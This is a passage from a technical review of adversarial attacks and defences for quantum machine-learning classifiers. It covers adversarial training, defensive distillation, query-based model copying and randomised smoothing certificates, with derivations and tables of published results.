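| 200-layer circuit | Clear gain, but not back to the clean level |

The limit on perturbation size used in training made little difference, and clean accuracy hardly fell. West and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not worthwhile against classical attackers. Their explanation is that the circuit learns much the same features with or without it, and the perturbations do look similar before and after retraining. A classical network gained far more from the same training.

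The gain against the 200-layer circuit's own examples may be smaller than it appears. West and colleagues call this attack white-box, but by their description they computed the examples on the undefended circuit and then applied them to the retrained ones. The attack is therefore white-box only against the undefended circuit, and the retrained circuits faced a transfer attack. Some of the gain would then appear after any retraining, because the examples were computed for a different circuit. Testing the same examples on a second 200-layer circuit, trained on clean images from a different starting point, would show how much.

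The examples from the 500-layer circuit come close to such a control, because they were generated from a different circuit than either the undefended or the retrained ones. Adversarial training made almost no difference against these examples, so there is no clear sign in this benchmark that it improved resistance to attackers who work from a different model.

A builder who expects only attacks carried over from ordinary image networks has little reason to use adversarial training on an amplitude-encoded circuit. But an attacker can simulate a ten-qubit circuit on a laptop, and adversarial examples made on one quantum circuit have fooled another. If the circuit reloads its data, an attacker can already use a classical Fourier network to make effective adversarial examples, and no one has published a test of adversarial training against such attacks.

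### Guarantees against attackers who can only edit the data

Dowling, West and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (published in *npj Quantum Information* in 2026), look for a theoretical basis for such resistance. They assume that the attacker can change only the classical data, before encoding, but may know the circuit completely, so the guarantees do not depend on secrecy. The circuit encodes the data once, applies a trained operation and takes the label from the sign of a readout between −1 and 1. This description excludes circuits that reload their data.

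| Attack | Amplitude encoding | Angle encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Change of at most ε to each of N values | Protection up to an ε that does not shrink with N | Protection only up to about 1/√N |
| Large change to a few values | Protection | Protection only if the circuit spreads information slowly |
| One change that works on every input | No result | Conjectured protection for chaotic circuits |

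The guarantee against small changes is the slope bound described earlier, under which a label is safe while the trace distance is below p − ½. Dowling and colleagues add an account of how far each encoding moves the state. With amplitude encoding, the lengths of the perturbation and the image both grow as √N, so their ratio stays the same if larger images have the same share of bright pixels. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9.4, and a change of 0.1 in all 784 pixels has a length of 2.8, so the trace distance can reach about 0.3. The label of a two-class circuit is then safe only if the correct class has a probability above 0.8.

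Dowling and colleagues argue that good training makes the readouts large enough. They say that if the average loss on a sufficiently large training set is below −½, inputs within a trace norm of ¼ (a trace distance of ⅛) will with high probability keep their correct labels. The loss here is minus the average margin, where the margin is the readout multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. But an average margin of ½ does not give every input a margin above ¼. The average would still be ½ if a third of the inputs had a margin of 1 and the rest exactly ¼, so the argument guarantees the label for only about a third of the inputs at that distance.

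This guarantee also cannot explain the one-way transfer, because it covers every change of a given size, no matter how the attacker found it. In the benchmark, attacks computed on the circuit itself succeeded at sizes where attacks from the convolutional network failed, so the circuit's resistance at those sizes depends on the direction of the change.

The effect of a large change to a few values also depends on the encoding. Turning one black pixel of a typical digit white moves the amplitude-encoded state by a trace distance of about 0.11, so the label cannot change if the correct class has a probability above 0.61. With angle encoding, changing a single value can turn the state into a perfectly distinguishable one. Protection then depends on whether the circuit carries the change to the measured qubit. Physicists quantify this spreading, called scrambling, with an out-of-time-ordered correlator,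 and the theorem limits the chance of a successful attack by the size of that correlator. If a shallow circuit never connects some input to the readout, editing that input is harmless, but the classifier also learns nothing from it.

The theorem also assumes that the encoded inputs are statistically similar to random quantum states. Dowling and colleagues concede that this assumption does not hold in general, and it fails for plain angle encoding, which produces only unentangled states. They cite evidence that trained circuits tend to scramble, and the theorem offers little protection for circuits that do.

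### One perturbation for every input

An attacker may not have time to compute a new perturbation for each input. In *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, Gong and Deng (2021) studied single perturbations that work on many inputs, as well as single adversarial examples that fool several quantum classifiers.

Wu and colleagues use a simple method to find the single perturbation. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at each of a sample of inputs and scales every gradient to length 1. Principal component analysis then finds the direction these gradients have most in common, and the attacker adds a step in that direction to every future input. The method has a weakness on two-class tasks, because the gradients of the two classes often point in opposite directions. The step then pushes one class across the boundary and the other further from it,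 which would leave about half of the labels correct if the classes are equally frequent.

Dowling and colleagues study when angle encoding rules out such attacks. If a circuit has no gates and reads the label from the first qubit, shifting the first input by π/2 (in their convention) reverses the readout for every image. If entangling gates come before the readout, reversing it requires a joint operation on many qubits, which an attacker who edits separate inputs cannot produce. Their theorem uses local-operator entanglement to measure how far the required operation is from anything the attacker can do. This entanglement grows steadily with depth in circuits that behave chaotically.

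The theorem covers only perturbations that reverse the sign of every readout without changing its size. A real attacker needs only to change the signs, and protection against that is a conjecture. Circuits made only of Clifford gates, which include the CNOT and quarter-turn rotations, are an exception because they can scramble strongly and still have a universal attack.

Simulations partly support the conjecture. Dowling and colleagues optimised universal attacks against random circuits. On deep circuits with more than six qubits, these attacks did no better than a strong random perturbation. The attacks did somewhat better against circuits trained to tell zeros from ones, but weakened once the circuit depth exceeded about twice the number of qubits.

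Making an attack no better than random noise gives only modest protection here. A strong random perturbation still flips about half of the labels, which reduces a two-class classifier to guessing. The attacker can no longer reverse the labels reliably but can still make the classifier useless, although changes this large would be easy to notice. Dowling and colleagues also point out that a few layers are enough for an accurate classifier on this task, so the extra layers serve only as protection.

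### Copying the classifier through queries

Attacks transfer best when the attacker's model resembles the target. An attacker who can send queries can increase the resemblance by training a substitute model to reproduce the target's answers. Lu and colleagues included such attacks among their black-box methods.

Amplitude encoding makes an unusually faithful copy possible. The class probability p depends on the pixels only through the quadratic formula given earlier, with its coefficients Aᵢⱼ. For a two-class circuit with 256 pixels, these form a symmetric matrix with 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 unknown numbers. An image in which only pixel i is bright gives pᵢ = Aᵢᵢ. An image in which pixels i and j are equally bright then gives

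$$A_{ij}=p_{ij}-\tfrac12\,(p_i+p_j).$$

The attacker has the entire function after 32,896 queries, without knowing the number of layers or any of the angles. Errors from the single-pixel images enter many of the other estimates, so the single-pixel images need more shots. With 100,000 shots for each single-pixel image and 1,000 for each two-pixel image, the total is about 58 million shots. The copy then predicts the probability for a typical digit with a standard error of about 0.03. Collecting the answers would take about 14 hours at 1,150 shots per second, the rate in Montalbano and Banchi's hardware trial.

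A defender could easily spot queries with only one or two bright pixels. The attacker could instead fit the same formula to the circuit's answers for ordinary digits, which also requires estimating fewer numbers because digits occupy only a small part of the space. Keeping an amplitude-encoded circuit secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can see its probabilities. Adversarial training would then help only as much as it does against a white-box attack.

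With angle encoding, copying the classifier exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If each of n inputs sets one rotation, the output is a combination of up to 3ⁿ terms, which is 59,049 for ten inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The attacker therefore has to use an approximation, such as the Fourier network.

### Estimating gradients from noisy answers

Zeroth-order optimisation needs no copy of the classifier. The attacker estimates the gradient by shifting each input value slightly up and down, one at a time, and comparing the two answers. Lu and colleagues included this method too. The shifts can be tiny against a neural network because its answers contain no noise, but shot noise in a quantum classifier's answers can hide the effect of such small shifts.

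For an input that sets the angle of one standard rotation, the slope of the class probability is exactly

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=\frac{p(x+s)-p(x-s)}{2\sin s}$$

for any shift s between 0 and π. With S shots per answer, the standard error of this estimate is at most 0.354/(√S sin s).

| Shift s | Standard error at 1,000 shots per answer | Shots per answer for a standard error of 0.01 | Shots for a gradient with ten inputs |
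|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 0.011 | 1,250 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 5,400 | 109,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 125,000 | 2.5 million |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 12.5 million | 250 million |

An attacker who copies the tiny shifts of classical attacks therefore needs thousands of times more shots than one who uses large shifts. An attacker can use large shifts without knowing the formula, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each slope, and the difference between the two answers has the correct sign for every s in this range. The permitted input range may limit the shift, and the formula no longer holds if the circuit uses an input more than once.

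Hiding the probabilities makes the attack harder, because an attacker who sees only labels has to search for the boundary, where the labels are least reliable. If the classifier takes a majority vote over 100 shots and the more likely label has a probability of 0.51 on each shot, the vote returns the less likely label about 42% of the time. The attacker would have to repeat the query about 105 times to be 95% sure which side of the boundary the input is on. NIST reports fewer than 1,000 queries for attacks on classical models. Repetition could raise that to tens of thousands, although inputs further from the boundary need fewer repetitions.

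A defender can increase this noise by using fewer shots, but only to a point, because the classifier's own labels would also become unreliable. The noise also doesn't remove any adversarial examples. Jin and colleagues' genetic algorithm can take up to 100,000 queries per image (200 candidates in each of 500 rounds), which a patient attacker could make if there were no query limit.

Adversarial training could increase the number of queries an attack needs by making the gradients smaller. This would hinder a query attack, but it can also be gradient masking, in which case an attacker with a good copy of the classifier can still find adversarial examples.

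### Missing tests of adversarially trained circuits

Published black-box tests almost all use undefended circuits. The table lists the main black-box attacks and the tests known for each.

| Attack | Undefended circuit | Adversarially trained circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a classical network | Lu; West; Wendlinger; Wu and their colleagues | West and colleagues, digits and clothing only |
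| Transfer from another quantum circuit | West; Wendlinger and their colleagues | West and colleagues, same circuit design at another depth |
| Substitute trained on the target's answers | Lu and colleagues | None known |
| Zeroth-order gradient estimates | Lu and colleagues | None known |
| Boundary search using labels only | None known | None known |
| Universal perturbation | Wu; Dowling and their colleagues | None known |

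The tests by West and colleagues used amplitude encoding in noise-free simulation. There is not even a basic transfer test from an independently trained model for adversarially trained circuits with angle encoding or repeated data loading. The closest hardware experiment, by Ren and colleagues, used stored examples from an earlier version of the same circuit. A substitute-model test would be easy to run in simulation. The researcher would train one copy on the undefended circuit's outputs and another on the defended circuit's outputs, with equal numbers of queries, and compare how often each circuit misclassifies adversarial examples made from its copy.

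## Defensive distillation on a quantum circuit

Unlike adversarial training, defensive distillation does not require the defender to run an attack throughout training. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) quotes the method's inventors calling this its most appealing aspect. Distillation would also save time on quantum hardware, since its two training runs on clean data would take about 30 days of processor time in the earlier ten-input example, compared with 49 days for adversarial training. But the method's success on classical networks lasted less than a year, and many quantum classifiers lack the mechanism behind it.

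### The method and its reported gains

The last layer of a classical network computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A temperature T divides the scores first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}} .$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, built a defence on this in four steps:

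1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training input at that temperature and store its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the student as the classifier.

A soft label might give an untidy 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", recording a resemblance to a 1 that the ordinary label leaves out. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to reduce overfitting and make the student less sensitive to small changes. They also showed that, for fixed scores, the slope of the probabilities with respect to the input shrinks as the temperature rises. They assumed that the trained weights would preserve this lower sensitivity once the temperature returned to 1,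 but said this needed further formal analysis.

Their test attack makes large changes to a small number of pixels, at most 112. They took 100 images from each data set and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes.

| Training | Attack success, MNIST digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
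| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) repeated the digit experiment with FGSM. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

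The row for T = 1 shows the effect of soft labels alone, because distillation at that temperature does not rescale the scores. The attack remained nearly as successful on digits and became more successful on photographs, so almost all of the gain came from the temperature.

Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, which they give as a 790% gain in robustness. However, their attack stopped at 112 of 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the second figure probably reflects that limit and is weak evidence of how far away the nearest adversarial example lies.

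### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

The argument about smaller slopes depends on the scores staying fixed, but training changes them. The loss at temperature T depends on the scores z only through the ratio z/T, so the optimiser can reach the same loss as at T = 1 by making every score T times larger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the absolute values of a network's scores averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

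When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these huge scores. If the highest score leads another by 104, the other class gets a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁴, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the loss shrinks in the same way. Papernot and colleagues measured the average gradient for each of 10,000 photographs and found it was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of them without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. This can happen without any change in the boundaries between the classes, although they took it as evidence of a smoother classifier.

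Carlini and Wagner therefore attacked the scores directly. To push an input towards a class t, their attack minimises the size of the change plus a multiple of

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

This expression contains no softmax, so it doesn't saturate. The number κ sets how far the target class must lead before the attack stops. With randomly chosen target classes, the attack succeeded on every image, with and without distillation.

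| Average change needed | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Nineteen pixels are 2.4% of a digit image, far below the 14.08% estimated with the weaker attack. Carlini and Wagner also trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their conclusion that distillation adds almost no value fits the digits better than the photographs, where the Euclidean length rose by about 80%. They varied the temperature only on digits, so the cause of that rise is unclear. Even so, a change of 0.023 is only about six of a pixel's 256 brightness levels.

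Attackers can often repair an older attack by dividing the scores by T again before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair did not work for FGSM, and they could not explain why.

They also broke the defence by transfer. They raised κ to make examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these examples fooled the distilled network too. The 2022 tutorial describes a similar black-box attack, in which researchers rebuilt the distilled models and fooled them with FGSM. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler attacks that predate Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation, and argues that the method cannot stop targeted attacks at all.

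### What changes when the scores are quantum readouts

This analysis is derived from the definitions. It is not a published finding, and no experiment has tested it. The outcome depends on what the designer of a variational quantum classifier uses as the scores.

A common choice is one expectation value per class, each between −1 and 1. For two classes, the softmax gives the first class the probability

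$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},\qquad d=z_1-z_2 ,$$

and d can never exceed 2. At T = 20 the highest possible probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·¹) = 0.525. Back at T = 1 it is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. With ten classes the limits are even lower, 0.109 at T = 20 and 0.451 at T = 1. Training cannot make the scores 20 times larger, so the softmax never saturates. This holds for any depth and any encoding, including circuits that load their data repeatedly.

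At T = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to d has magnitude 1 − p, which is at least 0.12 for two classes. The softmax can therefore shrink the attacker's gradient to no less than about a quarter of the size it has when both classes are equally probable. The readout may also change slowly with the input, especially near −1 or 1, but that is unrelated to the temperature.

The one-qubit classifier from the first section shows the difference. Its readout is z = cos(x + θ), with θ = 0.3, and its two scores are z and −z. The table gives values at x = 0.5 for this classifier and for a version that multiplies both scores by 50.

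| Version | Probability of the correct class | Slope of the loss | Change in x that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores z and −z, T = 20 | 0.517 | 0.035 | 0.771 |
| Scores z and −z, T = 1 | 0.801 | 0.285 | 0.771 |
| Scores 50z and −50z, T = 1 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.771 |

Lowering the temperature to 1 makes the slope eight times larger, so this last step of the method helps the attacker here. Multiplying the scores by 50 makes the slope almost zero. The label flips at the same input in every version, because neither the temperature nor the factor of 50 changes which score is larger.

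An attacker with access to the circuit can ignore the softmax, because it is a classical calculation after the measurement and the parameter-shift rule gives the slopes of the readouts directly. The number of shots needed to find the sign of a slope is therefore the same at every temperature.

#### What high-temperature training does instead

When scores are bounded, a high temperature affects training more than it affects the finished classifier's gradients. For two classes at T = 20, the teacher's loss always stays between 0.644 and 0.744, so someone who expects it to fall towards zero may wrongly conclude that training has failed.

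Over so narrow a range the loss is almost a straight line in d, so the optimiser mainly raises the average lead of the correct class, and which images gain matters much less. Suppose d now measures the correct class's lead, and one image is misclassified with d = −0.2 while another is correct with d = 1. At T = 1, raising d by 0.4 lowers the loss about twice as much for the misclassified image as for the other. At T = 20, the two reductions differ by only about 3%. High-temperature training may therefore widen the average margin while doing little to correct misclassified images. Whether that makes a circuit more or less robust depends on the data.

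The student's training is close to least squares. For two classes, the excess of its loss over the minimum is approximately

$$\frac{(d_{\text{student}}-d_{\text{teacher}})^2}{8T^2},$$

which at T = 20 never exceeds 0.005. The minimum is a student that copies the teacher's readouts exactly, and a circuit of the same design can reach it by adopting the teacher's angles. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that an ideal student would converge to its teacher in the classical case as well. Any difference in robustness would then have to come from imperfect training.

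#### Scores from measured probabilities

A designer can instead use the logarithm of each measured class probability as its score. At T = 1 the softmax then returns the measured probabilities, as in the circuit of Lu and colleagues. In theory the gap between two scores has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number. In practice, noise limits the gap. Depolarising noise of 1% replaces the state with a random one in 1% of runs, and half of those runs give the wrong answer. The correct class therefore has a probability of at most 0.995, and the gap is at most ln(0.995/0.005) = 5.29. At T = 20 the softmax gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.566.

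For the teacher to reach a probability of 0.9 at that temperature, the probability of the wrong outcome would have to be (1/9)²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far lower than any current quantum processor can achieve.

Overlapping data limit the class probabilities even on a perfect machine. As an earlier section showed, two images from different classes whose encoded states have a fidelity of 0.5 cannot both get their correct class with a probability above 0.85. With a finite number of shots, an outcome may also never occur, and its score would then be minus infinity. A usual remedy is to add half a count to each outcome, which makes the largest possible lead after 1,000 shots 7.6.

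| Two-class scores | What limits them | Largest lead | Highest probability at T = 20 | Highest probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation values | Range from −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.881 |
| Log probabilities | Two classes with a fidelity of 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.522 | 0.854 |
| Log probabilities | Depolarising noise of 1% | 5.29 | 0.566 | 0.995 |
| Log probabilities | 1,000 shots | 7.60 | 0.594 | 0.9995 |
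| Expectation values times 50 | Size of the trained weight | 100 | 0.993 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

#### A classical layer brings the old behaviour back

The last row describes many hybrid classifiers, in which a small classical layer multiplies the readouts by trainable weights. Those weights can grow with the training temperature, as they do in a neural network. The softmax then saturates at T = 1, so the gradient of the loss vanishes and simple attacks on the loss may fail.

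Carlini and Wagner's attack works here, as before, because the attacker skips the softmax and uses gradients of the scores or the readouts. An attacker who can only send queries and sees probabilities rounded to 1.000 will have difficulty estimating gradients from them, but can still use transfer attacks or searches based on labels alone.

The weights also magnify shot noise. An input exactly on the boundary has a true readout of zero, but with 1,000 shots and a weight of 50, a sampling error of one standard deviation is enough for the classifier to report 96% confidence in one of the labels. Its reported confidence would then be of little use for recognising doubtful inputs.

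### The published evidence

No direct test of defensive distillation on a variational quantum classifier is known. Ren and colleagues name defensive distillation among the notable defences but tried only adversarial training. In their 2026 survey, Razavi-Far and colleagues discuss adversarial training, gradient masking, preprocessing and certified defences, but report no trial of defensive distillation.

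In *Quantum Machine Learning for 6G Network Intelligence and Adversarial Threats*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues go further and recommend "quantum defensive distillation" as an ideal solution for security-sensitive applications. However, they describe the classical method, with a deep neural network and a softmax. They support the recommendation with a gain of up to 790% on classical data, which they credit to Lu and colleagues, but the number matches Papernot and colleagues' result on handwritten digits. Later in the article they rate the method as only moderately effective, and the only defence in their own experiment is adversarial training.

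#### A quantum teacher and a quantum student

The closest experiments use distillation for purposes other than defence. In *Distilling the knowledge with quantum neural networks*, Yan, Qian and colleagues (2026) wanted to compress large circuits into smaller ones. They used expectation values as scores, so the limits derived above apply to their circuits. At their temperature of 2, the highest probability a two-class circuit can assign to either class is 0.73. In the student's loss, they gave a weight of 0.8 to matching the teacher and 0.2 to matching the ordinary labels.

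The task was to tell two phases of a magnetic chain apart, and training was short, at 50 iterations.

| Simulated circuit | Accuracy without distillation | Accuracy with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 7 qubits, 2 layers | 98.3% | – |
| Student, 2 qubits, 2 layers | 52.3% | 81.7% |
| Student, 7 qubits, 1 layer | 86.0% | 99.8% |

Yan and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which teacher and student are the same circuit, and found that it sped up training. This closely resembles defensive distillation, apart from the low temperature and the share of ordinary labels. But they measured accuracy and training speed, which don't show whether the student is harder to attack. A student that learns faster may have wider margins after 50 iterations only because an ordinary circuit needs more iterations to reach them.

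The digit experiment would need a change before it could be used to test a defence. It compresses each image to a few numbers and rounds each of them to 0 or 1 before encoding. A small change to the image therefore usually has no effect, and the gradient through the rounding step is zero, so an attack that relied on this gradient would fail with or without distillation.

#### A quantum teacher and a classical student

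In *Structured Supervision from Quantum Models*, Naqvi, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a simulated quantum circuit to produce soft labels for a small classical network. The quantum teacher labelled only 43.27% of MNIST digits correctly, but its student reached 96.5%, since it also learned from the ordinary labels. The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the test images and rotated them by up to 60 degrees. Across all combinations of noise and rotation, the student averaged 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for a student with a classical teacher. They conclude that quantum soft labels make the student more robust to noise and rotation.

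| Test images | Student of the quantum teacher | Student of the classical teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.50% | 98.73% |
| Noise of 0.9, no rotation | 93.57% | 97.62% |
| No noise, rotated by 15° | 95.64% | 96.63% |
| No noise, rotated by 45° | 76.10% | 56.71% |
| Noise of 0.9, rotated by 45° | 65.12% | 53.89% |

The detailed results support only the part of the claim about large rotations. At 0 and 15 degrees, the student taught by the classical network was more accurate at every noise level, and at 0 degrees it also lost less accuracy to noise. Naqvi and colleagues also did not compare the student taught by the circuit with one taught by an equally inaccurate classical network, which would show whether the circuit contributed anything beyond vague labels.

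None of this tests whether distillation can defend a quantum classifier. The finished model contains no quantum circuit, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, and Naqvi and colleagues leave adversarial perturbations to future work. Their student was also underconfident, whereas defensive distillation produces extreme confidence. The student's confidence differed from its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. At 96.5% accuracy, nearly all of that gap must be underconfidence, so its average confidence was about 69%.

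#### Distilling a robust teacher

Classical research now mostly uses distillation to transfer robustness from an already robust teacher to a student. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarises recent work as finding that the robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation transfers it efficiently. One such method uses two teachers to improve the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy.

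In a quantum version, a developer could train a large circuit adversarially and then train a smaller one to match its readouts. Bounded scores would not prevent this, because the method does not depend on saturation. It would suit a developer who can simulate the large circuit but has to run the small one on hardware. The small circuit would still need to be tested against attacks, since it might match the large circuit's readouts on the training images but not how those readouts shift when the images change slightly.

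### Autoencoders that clean the input

Some authors also use "distillation" for an unrelated defence meant to remove the attack from the input with an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder that has learned what normal digits look like may discard the attacker's changes along with other unusual details. This defence uses no teacher, soft labels or temperature, so evidence for it doesn't apply to defensive distillation.

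The idea is a form of preprocessing, like image compression. Razavi-Far and colleagues cite a classical example in which retraining a network on JPEG-compressed photographs raised its accuracy on FGSM examples from 29% to 80%. They say there is still little research on explicit denoising before quantum encoding.

An autoencoder can itself be a quantum circuit. Yan and colleagues trained one to compress seven-qubit states for their two-qubit student, not to defend against attacks. It reconstructed the states with an average fidelity of 0.897. At that fidelity, the condition from the second section guarantees that a reconstruction keeps its label only if the classifier gave that label a probability above 0.80 on the original state. Retraining the classifier on reconstructed inputs would reduce the risk of changed labels.

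A quantum autoencoder cannot increase the trace distance between a clean state and an altered one, because no physical operation can. It can reduce that distance, but it may also bring different classes closer together. A classical autoencoder has no such limit and can turn a small pixel change into a large one.

How much a published result shows depends mainly on whether the attacker knew about the autoencoder. If the researchers computed their adversarial examples on the classifier alone, they tested a transfer attack. An informed attacker would treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one model and compute the gradient through both. With a classical autoencoder in front of an angle-encoded circuit, this takes no extra quantum computation, because the parameter-shift rule gives the gradient with respect to the reconstructed inputs and ordinary backpropagation extends it to the original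 pixels.

A fair comparison with adversarial training also requires attacking each defended model with examples computed on that model, under the same limit on perturbation size. If the autoencoder was trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, it has had a form of adversarial training, so the comparison should include attacks that were not used to train either defence.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

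A test of defensive distillation on eight or ten qubits could run on an ordinary computer. It would compare three versions of one circuit, which take their scores from expectation values, log probabilities and a trainable classical layer, respectively. For each version, the researcher would train teachers and students at temperatures of 1, 5, 20 and 100. As a control, the researcher should also train a second circuit on the ordinary labels, with the same starting angles and number of steps as the student. Repeating the experiment ten times with different starting angles would show how much robustness varies by chance.

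The researcher would then attack every student with PGD on the loss at temperature 1, PGD on the difference between the scores, and adversarial examples transferred from the control. The researcher should also use Carlini and Wagner's attack to record the smallest change that flips each label. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points.

The derivation above predicts the following results.

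| Source of the scores | PGD on the loss | PGD on the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation values | Works at every training temperature | Works about equally well |
| Log probabilities with 1% noise | Works at every training temperature | Works about equally well |
| Trainable classical layer | Increasingly fails as the temperature rises | Still works |

Distillation would be worth reconsidering if the smallest change that fools the student grew with temperature by more than it varied between repetitions. The builder should then run the same attacks on the teacher. If the teacher proved equally robust, the gain would come from high-temperature training, and the builder could skip training a student.

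## Randomised smoothing of the input

Unlike adversarial training and defensive distillation, randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. This certificate applies only to the majority label over noisy copies of the input, not to the original classifier's own output.

### The procedure and the theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an input x in four steps:

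1. Make 100 copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value. Classify the copies and note the most frequent label, A.
2. Classify a fresh set of 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit p for the probability that a noisy copy gets label A. They used 99.9% confidence.
4. If p exceeds one half, return A with a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

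The second set has to be fresh, because a label picked for its high count would look more probable than it is. The certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Its value at 0.9 is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. No change to x with a Euclidean length below 0.32 can alter the majority label, whether it moves one pixel by almost 0.32 or all 256 pixels by almost 0.02. With more than two classes, an upper limit s for the runner-up's probability allows a larger radius, (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(s)].

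In the proof, the classifier that is easiest to fool, among all those that give label A to a share p of the noisy copies, has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attacker has to move the centre of the noise that far before the share drops to one half. Any other classifier with the same p is at least as hard to fool, so the theorem holds however the classifier works internally. The theorem is also tight, since nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

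The number of copies also limits the radius. If 900 of 1,000 copies get label A, the lower confidence limit on the probability of A is about 0.87, and the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.28. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius is at most 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. The same smoothed network classified 67% correctly without any attack.

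### What changes when the outputs come from shots

The theorem covers "any deterministic or random function", so it applies to a quantum circuit, even with shot noise. The defender can choose how many shots to use for each noisy copy of the input.

One option is to run each copy many times and take the majority outcome as its label, which is then nearly certain. The other is to run each copy once and count its outcome. The fraction of class A outcomes then estimates the circuit's probability of class A averaged over the noise, and this average replaces p in the formula. With an average of 0.65 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 0.385 = 0.10.

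That result follows directly from the theorem and agrees with a more general version for soft classifiers, which return probabilities instead of labels. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) are among those who proved the general version, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. If h(x) is a class probability averaged over the noise, Φ⁻¹(h(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so it stays positive, and h stays above one half, within a distance σΦ⁻¹(h(x)) of x. Saxena, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) state the same radius for the average output of a quantum classifier in *Certifiably Robust Encoding Schemes*.

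When the total number of shots is fixed, taking only one per noisy copy can be inefficient. The next table compares different ways of dividing 100,000 shots among noisy copies, for a circuit that gives the correct class a probability of 0.65 on every copy, with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence. These values are calculated from the theorem and are not a published result.

| Shots per copy | Noisy copies | Share of copies with the correct vote | Certified radius |
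|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.650 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 11,111 | 0.828 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 4,000 | 0.940 | 0.36 |
| 101 | 990 | 0.999 | 0.59 |
| 1,001 | 99 | 1.000 | 0.37 |

With few shots per copy, measurement noise makes the votes unreliable, while very many shots per copy leave too few copies for a high confidence limit. The example makes voting look better than it would be in practice, because real noise pushes some copies close to the decision boundary, where even 101 shots give an unreliable vote.

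Single shots can also give the larger radius. If the correct class had a probability of 1 on 60% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest, the vote would give p = 0.60 and the average output would be 0.80. The two methods can return different labels for the same input, so a certificate computed with one may not hold for a classifier that uses the other.

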